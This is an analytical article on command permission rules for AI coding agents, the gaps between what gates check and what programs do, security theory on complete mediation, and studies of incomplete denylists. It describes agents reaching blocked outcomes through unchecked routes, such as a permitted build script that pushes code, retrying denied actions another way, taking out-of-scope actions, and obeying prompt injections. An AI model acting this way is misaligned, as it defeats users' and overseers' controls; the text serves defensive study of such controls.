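# Command permission rules for AI agents and the actions they do not check

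## How agents run commands and how permission rules check them

A terminal agent is software that lets a language model operate a computer through the command line, a text interface where users run programs by typing commands. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until the work is finished. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the open-source OpenCode. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that its user could run. This includes commands that start build tools and package managers, as well as commands that delete a directory or upload a private file.

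The makers of these agents therefore include a check called the command gate. Users write rules that allow some commands, refer others to a reviewer and refuse the rest, and the agent's software compares each requested command with the rules before running it. The gate checks only the commands the agent requests, so one permitted command can start a dozen other programs without the gate checking any of them.

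### From the model to the running process

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026), a study of the deny rules that people write for AI agents, finds that Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode share an architecture in which a harness connects a language model to a set of tools. The model only produces text, and the harness carries out every action on the computer. Anthropic defines the harness as the part that supplies file access, shell execution, permission gating and the loop that chains actions together.

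In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes one pass through the loop. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. For the shell tool, the arguments include the command, the directory to run it in and a time limit. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

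Permission checks happen after an agent makes a tool call and before the call runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first runs any hooks, which are small programs that users install to inspect calls. It then checks deny and ask rules, and the session's permission mode determines much of what happens to the remaining calls. A hook can block a call, but its approval does not override a deny or ask rule.

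A permitted call goes to the shell, the program that reads command lines and starts other programs. The shell starts a process, which may start others, and each can open files and network connections with the rights of the user's account. Chen and Lin place the trust boundary at the gate because whatever lies beyond it "faithfully executes whatever the gate admits". An operating-system sandbox adds a second barrier by limiting the files and network that a process and its children can reach, but in Claude Code the user has to turn it on.

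Permission rules are easy to confuse with instructions. Many projects keep a text file of guidance for the agent, which might ask it never to publish code without permission. The model will usually comply, but the harness does not enforce the request. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) distinguishes advisory instructions from three enforced layers (permission rules, sandboxing and operating system isolation) and considers confusing instructions with enforced controls the most common cause of loss of control.

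### Three lists and a reviewer

Chen and Lin describe the usual gate as three lists. The denylist holds commands that must never run, the allowlist holds commands that may run without human involvement, and the ask-list holds everything not on the other two. They define a deny rule as a function *r* that takes a command *c* and its arguments *a* and returns true or false. A denylist *L* blocks the command if *r*(*c*, *a*) is true for at least one rule *r* in *L*. The rule checks only the written form of the command, not what the command would do to the machine, and a denylist gives no protection against a command that its author did not think of.

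When several rules match the same command, the three products choose between them differently. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match regardless of how specific each rule is. A broad ban on a cloud provider's command-line tool therefore also blocks a harmless listing command that a narrower rule allows. OpenAI's *Rules* page explains that Codex applies the most restrictive matching rule, which has much the same effect. OpenCode's *Permissions* documentation says that the last matching rule applies, so users write the broad rule first and the exceptions after it.

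Because of this difference, rules copied from one product to another can behave unexpectedly. If a list first denies `git push`, which publishes code to a shared server, and then allows all `git` commands, Claude Code would block the push and OpenCode would allow it. Chen and Lin's general description, in which the denylist always takes precedence, therefore does not fit OpenCode's current rules. OpenCode does evaluate a separate layer of policies afterwards, which can turn an "allow" into a "deny" but never the reverse.

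The products also part ways over commands that no user-written rule mentions, and over commands too complex for the harness to analyze:

| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that prevails | Deny, then ask, then allow | The most restrictive match | The last match |
| Command that no user-written rule matches | In Manual mode the harness asks, except for a built-in set of read-only commands | Runs inside a sandbox under the standard preset; needs approval for network access or edits outside the workspace | Runs, because the base policy allows nearly everything |
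| Command too complex to analyze | In Manual mode the harness asks | The rules apply to the whole script as one command | The scanner returns an error and the command does not run |
| Reviewer | The user, or a classifier model in auto mode | The user by default, or a reviewer agent | The user, through the client program |

An allow rule also removes more protection in Codex than in other agents. Codex rules govern which commands may run outside the sandbox, so an allow rule removes both the approval prompt and the sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* reports that, in the company's own use of Codex, common benign commands run outside the sandbox without approval, while rules can block specific dangerous commands or send them for review. OpenAI still labels the rules feature experimental.

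The reviewer usually sees the command itself. Claude Code's prompt for `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, shows the command with a short description and lets the reviewer run it once, stop being asked about commands of that form, switch to auto mode, or refuse. The "don't ask again" option writes a permanent allow rule, which, according to Anthropic's documentation, applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository. OpenCode's "allow always" option works similarly, in that approving one form of a status command may save a rule that allows every later form of it. Reviewers therefore build up allowlists one approval at a time, in the middle of other work.

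Chen and Lin cite a figure that users accept 93% of approval requests, and conclude that approval fatigue makes the ask-list work almost like an allowlist. The figure supports this conclusion less firmly than they suggest, because an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. Better evidence would be the share of *dangerous* requests that users approve, which can't be determined from the overall acceptance rate.

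A model acting as the reviewer does not get tired, but Chen and Lin point out that it can hallucinate and that adversarial text can mislead it. It also reviews only what the harness sends it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer agent in Codex evaluates only actions that already need approval, and actions that stay inside the sandbox go ahead without extra review.

### An approved build command

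One sample configuration in Anthropic's permission documentation lets Claude Code run npm scripts and `git commit` without asking, and blocks commands that begin with `git push`. npm is a JavaScript package manager that also runs scripts a project has defined under short names, and a commit records a change in the project's local history. The evident aim is to let the agent build, test and save its work but leave publishing to a person.

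Suppose a developer adopts these rules on a project where a colleague has set up the build script to also commit the finished build and push it to the team's server. The developer asks the agent to check whether a small change compiles, and the agent requests `npm run build`.

| Step | What reached the gate | What the operating system did |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests the build | The text `npm run build` | Started the shell, which started npm |
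| npm looks up the build script | Nothing | Opened the project's configuration file and started the script |
| The script compiles the code | Nothing | Ran the compiler and wrote the output files |
| The script commits the result | Nothing | Ran git and wrote to the repository's history |
| The script publishes the result | Nothing | Ran git again, gave it the user's stored credentials and opened a connection to the server |

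Every rule worked as written. The harness compared `npm run build` with the ban on pushes and found no match, then found a match on the allowlist and ran the command. The ban would have stopped the agent if it had requested the push directly. Asking a human to approve the command would probably have changed little, because the prompt would have shown the same three words, and the reviewer would have had to open the script to learn about its last two steps. The model may learn about them from the script's output, but only after the code is on the server. Claude Code's checkpoints can restore files that the agent has edited, but Anthropic warns that they do not cover actions on remote systems.

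Anthropic's documentation acknowledges that its rules on reading and editing files cover the built-in file tools and the shell commands the harness recognizes, but not a script that opens files itself. It refers users to the sandbox for protection that covers every process.

In Codex, the outcome depends on whether the command runs inside the sandbox. By default, the sandbox makes the repository's history read-only and cuts off the network, and OpenAI's network rules apply to scripts and subprocesses as well as to the command that started them. The commit and the push would both fail, whatever the text of the command. But if the developer had written a Codex rule allowing `npm run build`, the command and its script would run outside the sandbox, and the script would push the code.

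### Coverage, interpretation and decision

A gate can let a harmful action through for several reasons, and the reasons call for different repairs.

The push in the build example is a *coverage* failure because the gate never received the action. Even a perfect rule about pushes or an expert reviewer would have made no difference. Other coverage failures come from tools that the check does not apply to. Bolin notes that Codex sandboxes only its own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers (add-on programs that connect an agent to outside services) have to enforce their own limits. Moving the check closer to the effect, to a point that every process has to pass, improves coverage, as does closing an unchecked route.

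In an *interpretation* failure, the text reaches the gate, but the gate misinterprets what it would do. Much of the engineering in these products goes into preventing this. Claude Code splits a chain of commands and requires permission for each part, and a deny rule takes effect if any part matches. It also strips certain wrappers, such as one that sets a time limit, so that a rule about `npm test` still applies to the wrapped version. Codex splits simple chains in a similar way, but it treats a script that uses variables, redirection or control flow as a single command, so that an allow rule for one part doesn't approve the rest.

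Such parsing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Anthropic states that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program", since the same program can be invoked by a command written differently. The incomplete denylists that Chen and Lin study also lead to interpretation failures. The gate receives a command that plainly produces the unwanted effect, but no rule links the two. Better parsing, longer lists, and refusing or referring commands the parser cannot handle all help with interpretation failures.

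A *decision* failure is a mistake of judgment about an action that the gate has described correctly. For example, a reviewer might understand a `git push` command but approve it before the work is ready to publish. A model reviewer might conclude that the user authorized a deletion when the user meant a different folder. Codex's reviewer policy requires this kind of judgment because it permits high-risk actions only with sufficient authorization from the user, and the reviewer must decide what counts as sufficient. Blocking harmless work is also a decision failure. The remedy is clearer policies and better reviewers.

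A workable way to tell coverage failures from interpretation failures is to check whether the material the gate received contains the harmful operation. The gate received only the command `npm run build`, and the publishing step was in a script it never opened, so this counts as a coverage failure, even though one could argue that the gate misinterpreted the command. If the harness began reading scripts before running them, the gate would receive the publishing step, and a push that still got through would count as an interpretation failure. A test that gives a gate a list of dangerous commands and counts how many it blocks measures interpretation and decision together. It cannot detect a coverage failure, because the tester has already delivered every action to the gate.

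### Accidents and attacks

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, argues that even a perfectly aligned model can carry out a dangerous action if nothing around it limits what is possible. The survey also argues that an attacker who has taken control of a model gains nothing if the execution layer blocks the action. This second claim holds only for actions that reach the execution layer, because it cannot block the others.

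In the build script example, nobody wanted to get around the ban on pushes, and the agent did what the developer asked. Agents also do more than their users ask. Rashidi reports that they took benign but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. Many out-of-scope actions do no damage, but users had not thought about them when writing the rules.

The agent loop can also cause accidents. When the harness blocks a command, the model receives the refusal as text and can continue working. If a user declines a request in Claude Code and adds a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason for the denial, and the session continues. The model may then, without intending to evade anyone, try to finish the task by doing the same thing in a way that no rule covers.

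Most attacks reach the agent through what it reads. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, a file or a code repository, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Chen and Lin's threat model assumes that the attacker can use this to dictate which commands the agent proposes, and also knows the rules in full. The second assumption is realistic because many projects keep their permission rules in the repository. An attack may even take effect before the permission check is in place. Rashidi confirmed in the US National Vulnerability Database that versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the startup trust dialog. Anthropic has since patched the flaw.

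When an agent is working in good faith, the useful measure is how often its ordinary work bypasses the permission check, and a rare gap may be tolerable. A low average rate gives little assurance against an attacker, who can deliberately choose a way to act that the rules don't check and needs only one that has a serious effect.

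## What theory says about judging a command before it runs

The problem of an attacker who knows the rules and needs only one unchecked route is much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and many of them would write their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes an expert panel's proposal for protecting classified data from a hostile user who has a legitimate account and can run any program. Computers at the time had controls, but their designers had meant them to contain accidents and errors.

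### The reference monitor

The panel built its proposal on a concept called the reference monitor. Under this concept, a mechanism checks every reference that a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of the references that the user or program may make. The list can take the form of a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each protected object, and entries such as "read", "write" or "execute". Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism:

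1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must check every reference, without exception.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyze and test it completely.

The mechanism must be tamper-proof for obvious reasons. It must also check every program, and Anderson adds that any programs exempt from the checks become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and fully analyzable. Finally, the mechanism must be open to complete analysis, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. Anderson did not think attempted break-ins could replace this analysis, since a system's security is still unknown after a team of testers fails to break into it.

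Anderson then applied the requirements to a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a form of reference monitoring. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not cover every reference. Even if the operating system itself was counted as the checking mechanism, it did not meet the requirements. At 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too large to analyze completely, and several teams had broken into it, which showed that it resisted tampering poorly.

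In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the second requirement complete mediation. The system must check that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. This gives designers a reason to distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier decision, because the authority behind that decision may have changed.

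Command gates have had both problems. Claude Code's trust-dialog flaw, since patched, was a failure of mediation at start-up. The "don't ask again" option creates a remembered decision. If a user chooses it for `npm test`, the approval still applies after someone rewrites the script that `npm test` runs.

### A command gate against the three requirements

Whether a gate is tamper-proof depends on where it keeps its rules. If the rules are in the repository that the agent edits, the gate is tamper-proof only if something outside the agent's processes, such as a sandbox that makes the rules read-only, prevents those processes from changing them.

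The gate does not check every reference, and its designers never intended it to. By Anderson's reasoning, npm, the compiler and the build script in the earlier example are part of the security mechanism because they run unchecked. But a build script is an ordinary project file that a colleague or the agent itself may edit at any time.

A function that compares a command with a list is small, but the code around it grows quickly because the harness also has to parse the shell's language. A language model acting as the reviewer cannot currently meet the requirement, because nobody knows how to determine by analysis how it will answer for every possible command.

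Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why a denylist is weaker than an allowlist. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in an allowlist usually blocks legitimate work, so people notice it quickly, whereas a mistake in a denylist lets something through that people may never notice in normal use.

A command gate can be useful even though it is not a reference monitor. Saltzer and Schroeder offer their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and ask designers who violate one to check that any resulting trouble is accounted for or unimportant. They also describe systems that offer no real protection but include features for preventing mistakes. These features may work well enough that any breach is probably deliberate, but Saltzer and Schroeder do not call this security. A command gate resembles these features, except that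 an agent can get past it without anyone intending a breach.

### Why no checker can predict every effect

The build script would have been easy to judge if the gate had read it. But there are mathematical limits to what a gate can determine about programs in general, even if it has their full text and a sophisticated way to analyze them.

Suppose someone had a perfect checker, *D*. Given the text of any program and its input, *D* always finishes and correctly answers whether running the program would delete a file. With *D*, one could find out whether an arbitrary program *P* ever finishes on an input *x*:

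1. Write a new program *Q* that begins by running *P* on *x* in a simulation, so that nothing *P* does can delete a real file.
2. Make the final step of *Q* delete a file that exists for this purpose.
3. *Q* reaches its final step only if *P* finishes. *Q* therefore deletes a file if *P* finishes on *x*, and deletes nothing if *P* runs forever.
4. Give *Q* to *D*. If *D* answers that *Q* deletes a file, *P* finishes. If *D* answers that it doesn't, *P* runs forever.

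This procedure would solve the halting problem, which no program can solve. Suppose a program *H* could always determine whether a given program finishes on a given input. We could then write a program *C* that takes the text of a program and uses *H* to check whether that program finishes when its input is its own text. *C* runs forever if *H* outputs "finishes", and stops if *H* outputs "runs forever". When *C* runs on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever *H* outputs about it, so *H* is wrong in both cases. *H* therefore cannot exist, and neither can *D*. The same argument works for sending data or any other effect that a program can produce.

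This result rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker could still be right about every program in a particular project. The result also assumes that the checker has the whole program and its input, while a command gate usually has much less. Undecidability did not cause the push in the build example.

### Refusing what the gate cannot analyze

A gate can stop every dangerous program without judging every program correctly, provided its analysis is sound and it has the complete program. It does this by allowing only the programs it can show to be harmless and refusing all others, including those it cannot classify.

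A gate that refuses every program has a miss rate of zero but is useless. Any gate that always gives an answer and never lets a dangerous program through must refuse infinitely many harmless ones. If it wrongly refused only a finite number, adding a list of those exceptions would make it a perfect checker, which cannot exist. The proof does not establish whether anyone would want to run those harmless programs.

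Another option is to limit what users can express. Anderson thought that a secure database query system was feasible even on the flawed machines of the time, provided that it checked every reference to the data and that users could not do general programming with it. Unix administrators can limit users in a similar way with a restricted shell, which allows only certain commands, or sudo, which lets a user run listed commands with another account's privileges. Both check the command that the user enters. By default, neither checks everything that a permitted program then starts, so users can do whatever the most flexible program on the list allows. A coding agent can hardly meet Anderson's second condition, because its job is general programming.

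*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes leaving the analysis of a tool call to the agent. The parties write down what must remain true, for example that total spending stays within a budget. For each call, software called the Airlock works out what must be proved, and the agent has to supply a mathematical proof. The Airlock runs the call only if a proof checker accepts the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the Airlock never has to decide an undecidable question itself.

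Requiring an agent to prove that a call is safe still produces false alarms, because safe calls are rejected when the agent cannot find a proof. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that no general procedure can decide every statement their system can express, that some proofs may take too long to find, and that cautious models of the tools can exclude safe calls. They want evaluations to report completed tasks alongside violations, so that a system cannot score well by rejecting everything.

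### Checking at the moment of the effect

It can be impossible to predict whether a program will delete a file. But the program has to request the deletion from the operating system, and a check at that point requires no prediction. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce in this way. The monitor follows the steps of a running program and stops it if the next step would violate the policy. It has no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead. The theory does not cover tools that analyze a program's text before it runs.

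Schneider represents an execution as a sequence of steps, *σ*, and shows that an enforceable policy must meet three conditions:

- **One can judge each execution separately.** There is a test *p* such that a program satisfies the policy exactly when *p*(*σ*) is true for every execution *σ* that the program can produce.
- **Later steps cannot repair a violation.** If a partial execution *τ* fails the test, so does every continuation of it: not *p*(*τ*) implies not *p*(*τσ*) for every *σ*. The monitor cannot wait to see whether things improve, because the program might stop first.
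- **Every violation shows within a finite number of steps.** If *σ* fails the test, there is some number *i* such that the first *i* steps of *σ* already fail it.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties, and they require that some bad thing never happens. Basin (2012) gives history-based access control, where permission depends on earlier actions, as an example. Schneider's own examples show where the boundary runs:

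| Policy | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users perform only authorized operations on an object | Yes | The unauthorized operation is itself the violation |
| A program sends no messages after reading a file | Yes | The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file |
| Observers can infer nothing about a secret value | Only through a stricter policy | The answer depends on what other executions would have produced |
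| Every user eventually gets access to a resource | No | Any wait, however long, could still end |
| No user waits longer than a fixed number of seconds | No | The monitor can stop a program but not the clock |

The last policy is a safety property, so being one is necessary for enforcement but not sufficient.

For an agent, the first two rows matter most. A monitor that guards a file checks the policy when a script is about to delete the file, so it does not need to predict whether the script will ever do so. The check is equally easy however long the script is. By then, however, the script's earlier steps have already run. In the build example, a monitor on network connections would have stopped the push, but only after the script had committed the result to the repository's history.

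Schneider's result also rests on assumptions that match Anderson's requirements. The monitor must receive every relevant step, the program must not be able to interfere with the monitor, and the monitor must have enough control to stop the program. The policy's author must also define the prohibited actions completely. A rule against sending messages after reading a file works as intended only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". A denylist that defines "send" by the names of a few commands misses most of them. A check on outgoing network connections covers more of them, because many different commands end in that same operation.

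### What happened when people built such a monitor

*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes practical problems with security tools that intercept system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, or core of the operating system. The lessons came from Janus, a tool that held each sensitive call while a separate program checked it against a policy. Janus covered far more than a command gate does, because the same policy applied to any process that a monitored program started. Garfinkel still found five kinds of failure, most of which arose because the check and the execution took place in different parts of the system.

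Janus had to duplicate some of the operating system's work, such as determining which file a name refers to, and it sometimes got this wrong. Experienced Unix programmers made one of these errors, and several other people read the code without noticing it before a rewrite exposed it several years later. Garfinkel's remedy was to have the kernel interpret file names, so that the check and the execution used the same interpretation. A command gate has the same problem whenever it parses a command that the shell will parse again.

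Janus also had a timing problem. After it approved a call but before the kernel carried it out, another process could change what the call referred to. This gap was very short, but a command gate that waits for a person can leave a gap of minutes, during which the files an approved command refers to may change.

Programs could also reach protected resources indirectly, for example through another process that unintentionally gave them access. Garfinkel advised identifying every way a process can reach a resource, alone or together with other processes. Garfinkel also describes three successively stricter bans on operations involving a single file system feature. Each left a hole, and Garfinkel concludes that bans alone probably could not solve the problem.

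Refusals also had side effects. Some programs start with high privileges and then request lower ones without checking whether the request succeeded. If a monitor refuses that request, the program keeps running with higher privileges than its designers intended. Garfinkel found this fault in several common server programs.

The case for checking at the moment of the effect still holds despite these failures. They show that a check at the right boundary can still miss routes or misinterpret its input, and that moving part of the check into the kernel removes some of the discrepancies.

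### No other way to act, and the power to stop

Two papers from 2026 restate these conditions for AI agents. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their contracts hold even for a malicious agent, but the proof assumes that the agent can affect what the contracts protect only through the Airlock. They consider what happens if the agent can bypass it, for instance by making a payment directly. If the Airlock's records do not show the payment, they no longer match what has happened. If the records do show it, the models used in the proofs either omit the change, and are then wrong, or include it. If they include it, no proof can succeed while such a payment remains possible, and the agent cannot do its job. Detecting the payment afterwards does not help, because the guarantee was supposed to hold at every instant. They note that two other recent systems for enforcing rules on agents, FORGE and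 Alignment Contracts, also depend on complete mediation.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, distinguishes observing an action from preventing it. Telemetry, a system's measurements and logs, records actions but does not block them. The last chance to block an action without having to undo it comes just before the tool call takes effect outside the system. Tallam, who is affiliated with the software vendor Kamiwaza, also describes how an agent can evade a rule that requires approval for a particular action by using a different action with the same consequence. Tallam proposes requiring approval for the underlying capability, whichever action uses it. Tallam argues for the architecture's guarantees informally and does not test the full architecture with a live agent.

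Saltzer and Schroeder considered when a reliable record of a breach might replace prevention. For example, a commander who knows that an enemy has seen a tactical plan can draw up a new one. Saltzer and Schroeder found that computer systems rarely used this approach, because an intruder who has broken the security can often erase the evidence. A log of a file deleted by a coding agent is useful if a backup exists. If the agent publishes a password, the owner can at least learn of it from the log and change it, but a log can't make published private data private again.

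None of these results shows how often actions go unchecked. Complete mediation fails if one route is unchecked, whether agents use that route every hour or never. The halting argument proves that every checker will fail on some programs, but it gives no reason to expect those programs in an ordinary software project. For a given gate, theory can establish that interception coverage is below 100%, but not whether it is 99% or 30%. Finding the actual figure requires data on the rules people write, the commands agents request and what the programs behind those commands do.

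## Surveys of the permission rules people write

Many projects keep their permission rules in public settings files on GitHub. In June 2026 Chen and Lin used these files to find out how completely real denylists block the operations they address. They collected 1,709 denylists written for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, with 13,332 rules in total, or about eight per list.

### What counts as a gap in a list

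A deny rule names a command, but its author usually wants to prevent an effect, such as the loss of a file. Chen and Lin therefore translate commands into seven *operations* on the file system: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, changing its access permissions, and changing its owner or group. Moving a file counts as a copy followed by a deletion. They do not count running code as an operation because it leaves no single trace in the file system. Instead, they classify a list meant to stop code execution by the file operations that the banned commands can perform.

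Three definitions follow, for a denylist *L*, a computer *h* and an operation *o*:

- *L* **blocks** *o* if some command *c* on *h*, with some arguments *a*, performs *o* and matches a rule in *L*.
- *L* **fully blocks** *o* if it blocks *o* and, for every *c* and *a*, whenever *c* with *a* performs *o*, *L* has a rule that matches.
- *L* **incompletely blocks** *o* if it blocks *o*, but at least one *c* with some *a* performs *o* and matches no rule in *L*.

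Suppose four commands on a machine can delete a file. A list that bans all four blocks deletion fully, and a list that bans only some of them blocks it incompletely. A list that bans none is not counted, because its author may have had good reason to ignore deletion.

Chen and Lin used a language model to propose commands that might perform an operation, then ran each one in a sandbox and checked for the side effect. For deletion, they checked whether a test file had disappeared. For reading, they put a random string in the file and checked whether the command's output contained it. These checks kept the model's wrong proposals from being reported as gaps.

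### How many lists have gaps

For each of the seven operations, Chen and Lin took the lists that banned at least one way of performing it and calculated the share that left another way open. This share ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%.

Each of the seven percentages behind the range has its own denominator, so the range is not the share of all 1,709 lists that have a gap, although the paper's abstract words it that way. A list that bans commands for both reading and deleting counts towards two of the denominators, while a list that only bans publishing code may count towards none. The percentages also count lists rather than dangerous actions, so they are not miss rates, and a list with one obscure gap has the same weight as a list with a hundred gaps.

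Rates were at least about 46% for every operation in all three agents, and no agent had consistently better lists than the others. Other agents have related weaknesses. *GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey of eleven open-source agents by the security company Adversa AI, found ten of them exploitable. Five were exploitable because their text filters failed wholly or partly, and the other five because they had no such filter or relied on a sandbox that users can turn off.

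Chen and Lin also compared projects by their GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. Projects with at least 1,000 stars had the lowest rate for four of the seven operations, but no group had a rate below about 44%. This is weak evidence that prominent projects write better lists, because only 11 of the 1,709 lists came from such projects, and one list can change that group's rate by at least nine percentage points. About 95% of the lists came from projects with fewer than 100 stars, so the results mostly describe small projects.

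The agents' shares of the sample also differ from their shares on GitHub. Chen and Lin found Claude Code denylists in 24,453 repositories and randomly sampled 1,000 of them to save time. They had only 136 lists for Codex, whose command rules were new, and 573 for OpenCode. Since the rates were high for every agent, a different mix would probably not change the overall finding much.

To estimate the work of repairing a list, Chen and Lin counted the entries that an author would have to add to block each operation fully:

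| Operation | Fewest additions | Average | Most additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change access permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

Fully blocking every operation that a list already blocked in part took 180 additions on average and up to 603. This average is lower than the average for file reading alone, presumably because many lists do not ban any way of reading files. Chen and Lin describe the additions as commands, but their analysis of causes covers only 144 distinct commands, fewer than the additions needed for reading, so the larger numbers probably include several forms of the same command.

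A script could write 217 rules in a moment, but the list would need constant upkeep because the set of commands differs from one machine to another and grows whenever someone installs a program. Additional bans can also stop harmless work, especially if they cover commands with many uses. Permissions and ownership require far fewer rules, and a careful author could plausibly close every known gap there on a particular machine.

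### Why authors leave gaps

Chen and Lin tested three possible explanations. The first was that rule writers leave out commands they have never heard of. Chen and Lin estimated how well known each command was from its rank in the Debian Popularity Contest, a survey of software installed on computers running Debian Linux. For each operation, they fitted a logistic regression to estimate how the probability that a command was a gap changed with its popularity. Less popular commands were more likely to be gaps, with a smallest p-value of 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, although popularity made almost no difference for deletion.

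The regression is consistent with the ignorance explanation but doesn't establish it. It appears to count a command as a gap if even one list omits it, and with so many lists, nearly every command that can perform an operation will be missing from at least one. The result may therefore show mainly that less popular commands are more often able to perform these operations, regardless of what authors know. An author might also know a rare command but leave it out because agents hardly ever use it.

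The second explanation is versatility. An author may deliberately leave a command available because it has harmless uses, even though it can also perform a blocked operation. Chen and Lin compared 35 commands that perform several of the seven operations with 109 that perform only one. The median multi-purpose command got past 664 lists, compared with 281 for the median single-purpose command. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006), with a Cliff's delta of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is a small effect by the thresholds that Chen and Lin quote. A randomly chosen multi-purpose command got past more lists than a randomly chosen single-purpose one about 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

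Chen and Lin added up the lists across all seven operations, so a command had one chance to count as a gap for each operation it performs. The multi-purpose group would therefore tend to score higher even if no list author had left out a command on purpose. The comparison shows that multi-purpose commands get past more lists, but it doesn't show why the list authors omitted them.

Chen and Lin rejected the third explanation, that people who write rules overlook commands whose everyday purpose hides what else they can do. They tested it with the TLDR pages, a community collection of short guides to the most common uses of each command. If hidden abilities caused most gaps, gaps should be more frequent among commands whose guide does not mention the operation. Instead, 40.1% of commands were confirmed gaps where the guide mentioned the operation, compared with 5.7% where it did not. For reading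 files, the figures were 45.0% and 15.3%. Chen and Lin concluded that most of the overlooked commands are documented "in plain sight".

That conclusion also depends on the size of each group. If the guides for 50 commands mentioned an operation and the guides for 950 did not, the two percentages would give about 20 gaps in the first group and 54 in the second, so most gaps would be hidden after all. A command whose guide mentions reading files is also more likely to be able to read files. A fairer test of all three explanations would take only the commands that can perform a given operation and compare the ones that authors list with the ones they leave out.

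The best way to help someone maintaining a list depends on why commands are missing from it, which is uncertain. If authors don't know certain commands, a tool that suggests missing entries would help. If they leave commands out because they need them, those suggestions would be useless, and they would need a control that can distinguish a command's harmful uses from its harmless ones.

### What the authors of the lists wanted

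All of these figures depend on what each list was meant to do. Chen and Lin infer this from the rules, and acknowledge that finding out precisely would take in-depth interviews. They argue that someone who wants to block an operation will ban at least one command that performs it. They also argue that people keep their lists short because needless bans get in the way of development, so a ban is a sign that the person who wrote it wanted to block the operation.

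The first argument soundly shows that people who want to block deletion will ban some deletion command. The study, however, needs the converse, that people who ban a deletion command want to block deletion. The second argument is meant to show this, but a short list is equally consistent with a narrower aim.

The inference is convincing in some cases. One list in the study has seven rules against commands that would display `.env` files, which often hold passwords and other secrets. Its author evidently wanted to keep the agent from reading those files, and any other command that prints them defeats that purpose. But a developer who once lost a folder to a careless recursive deletion might ban only that form of the command, and may be happy for the agent to delete temporary files in other ways. The study's deletion operation records only the path of the deleted file, so it cannot express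 this narrower aim, and the developer's list would probably count as an incomplete attempt to block deletion.

Many people also write down what they want in ordinary language, which gives some direct evidence of their wishes. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public copies of CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions that Claude Code gives to its model. Yan searched them for words such as "must" and "never", and a language model classified 870 of the resulting passages as security rules. The study examined whether one of Claude Code's built-in controls, such as a permission rule or a sandbox setting, could enforce each rule in full without extra code.

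An estimated 4.4% of the security rules had a matching control (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). This estimate uses the strict standard that resulted after two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 passages and settled their disagreements. The language model's figure was 16.6%, but only about a third of its matches agreed with the practitioners' labels. It most often erred by accepting a control that could recognize the command in a rule but not the rule's conditions.

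A deny rule works well for a complete ban on publishing a package, but not for an instruction to publish *only when cutting a release*. A permission rule can block every publication or require approval for each one, but it cannot distinguish those that belong to a release. Other instructions depend on a file's contents, as in "never commit secrets", or on the state of another system. People can at best approximate such instructions with a deny rule.

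The 4.4% figure has limits. Yan did not count a control as a match if it would also block many safe actions, and the word search found only about two-thirds of the security rules in a sample of files that a practitioner read in full. People may also use prose specifically for wishes they could not express as permission rules, which would make the permission system look less capable in CLAUDE.md files than it is. Even so, the examples show that security wishes often have conditions, so it is risky to infer an unconditional aim from a single banned command.

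Some lists that Chen and Lin count as fragile in the denylist study may therefore do all that the people who wrote them expected. Others were written by people who wanted something that no list of commands could provide, however complete. Yan notes that Claude Code's sandbox has a setting that stops sandboxed shell commands from accessing named credential files, so people who want to protect particular secrets do not have to list every command that could read them.

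### What a gap makes possible

Chen and Lin expect their figures to understate the problem because the language model can propose only some of the commands that would get past a list. A more thorough search could find more gaps. They ran every command they report, so they describe all the reported gaps as true positives.

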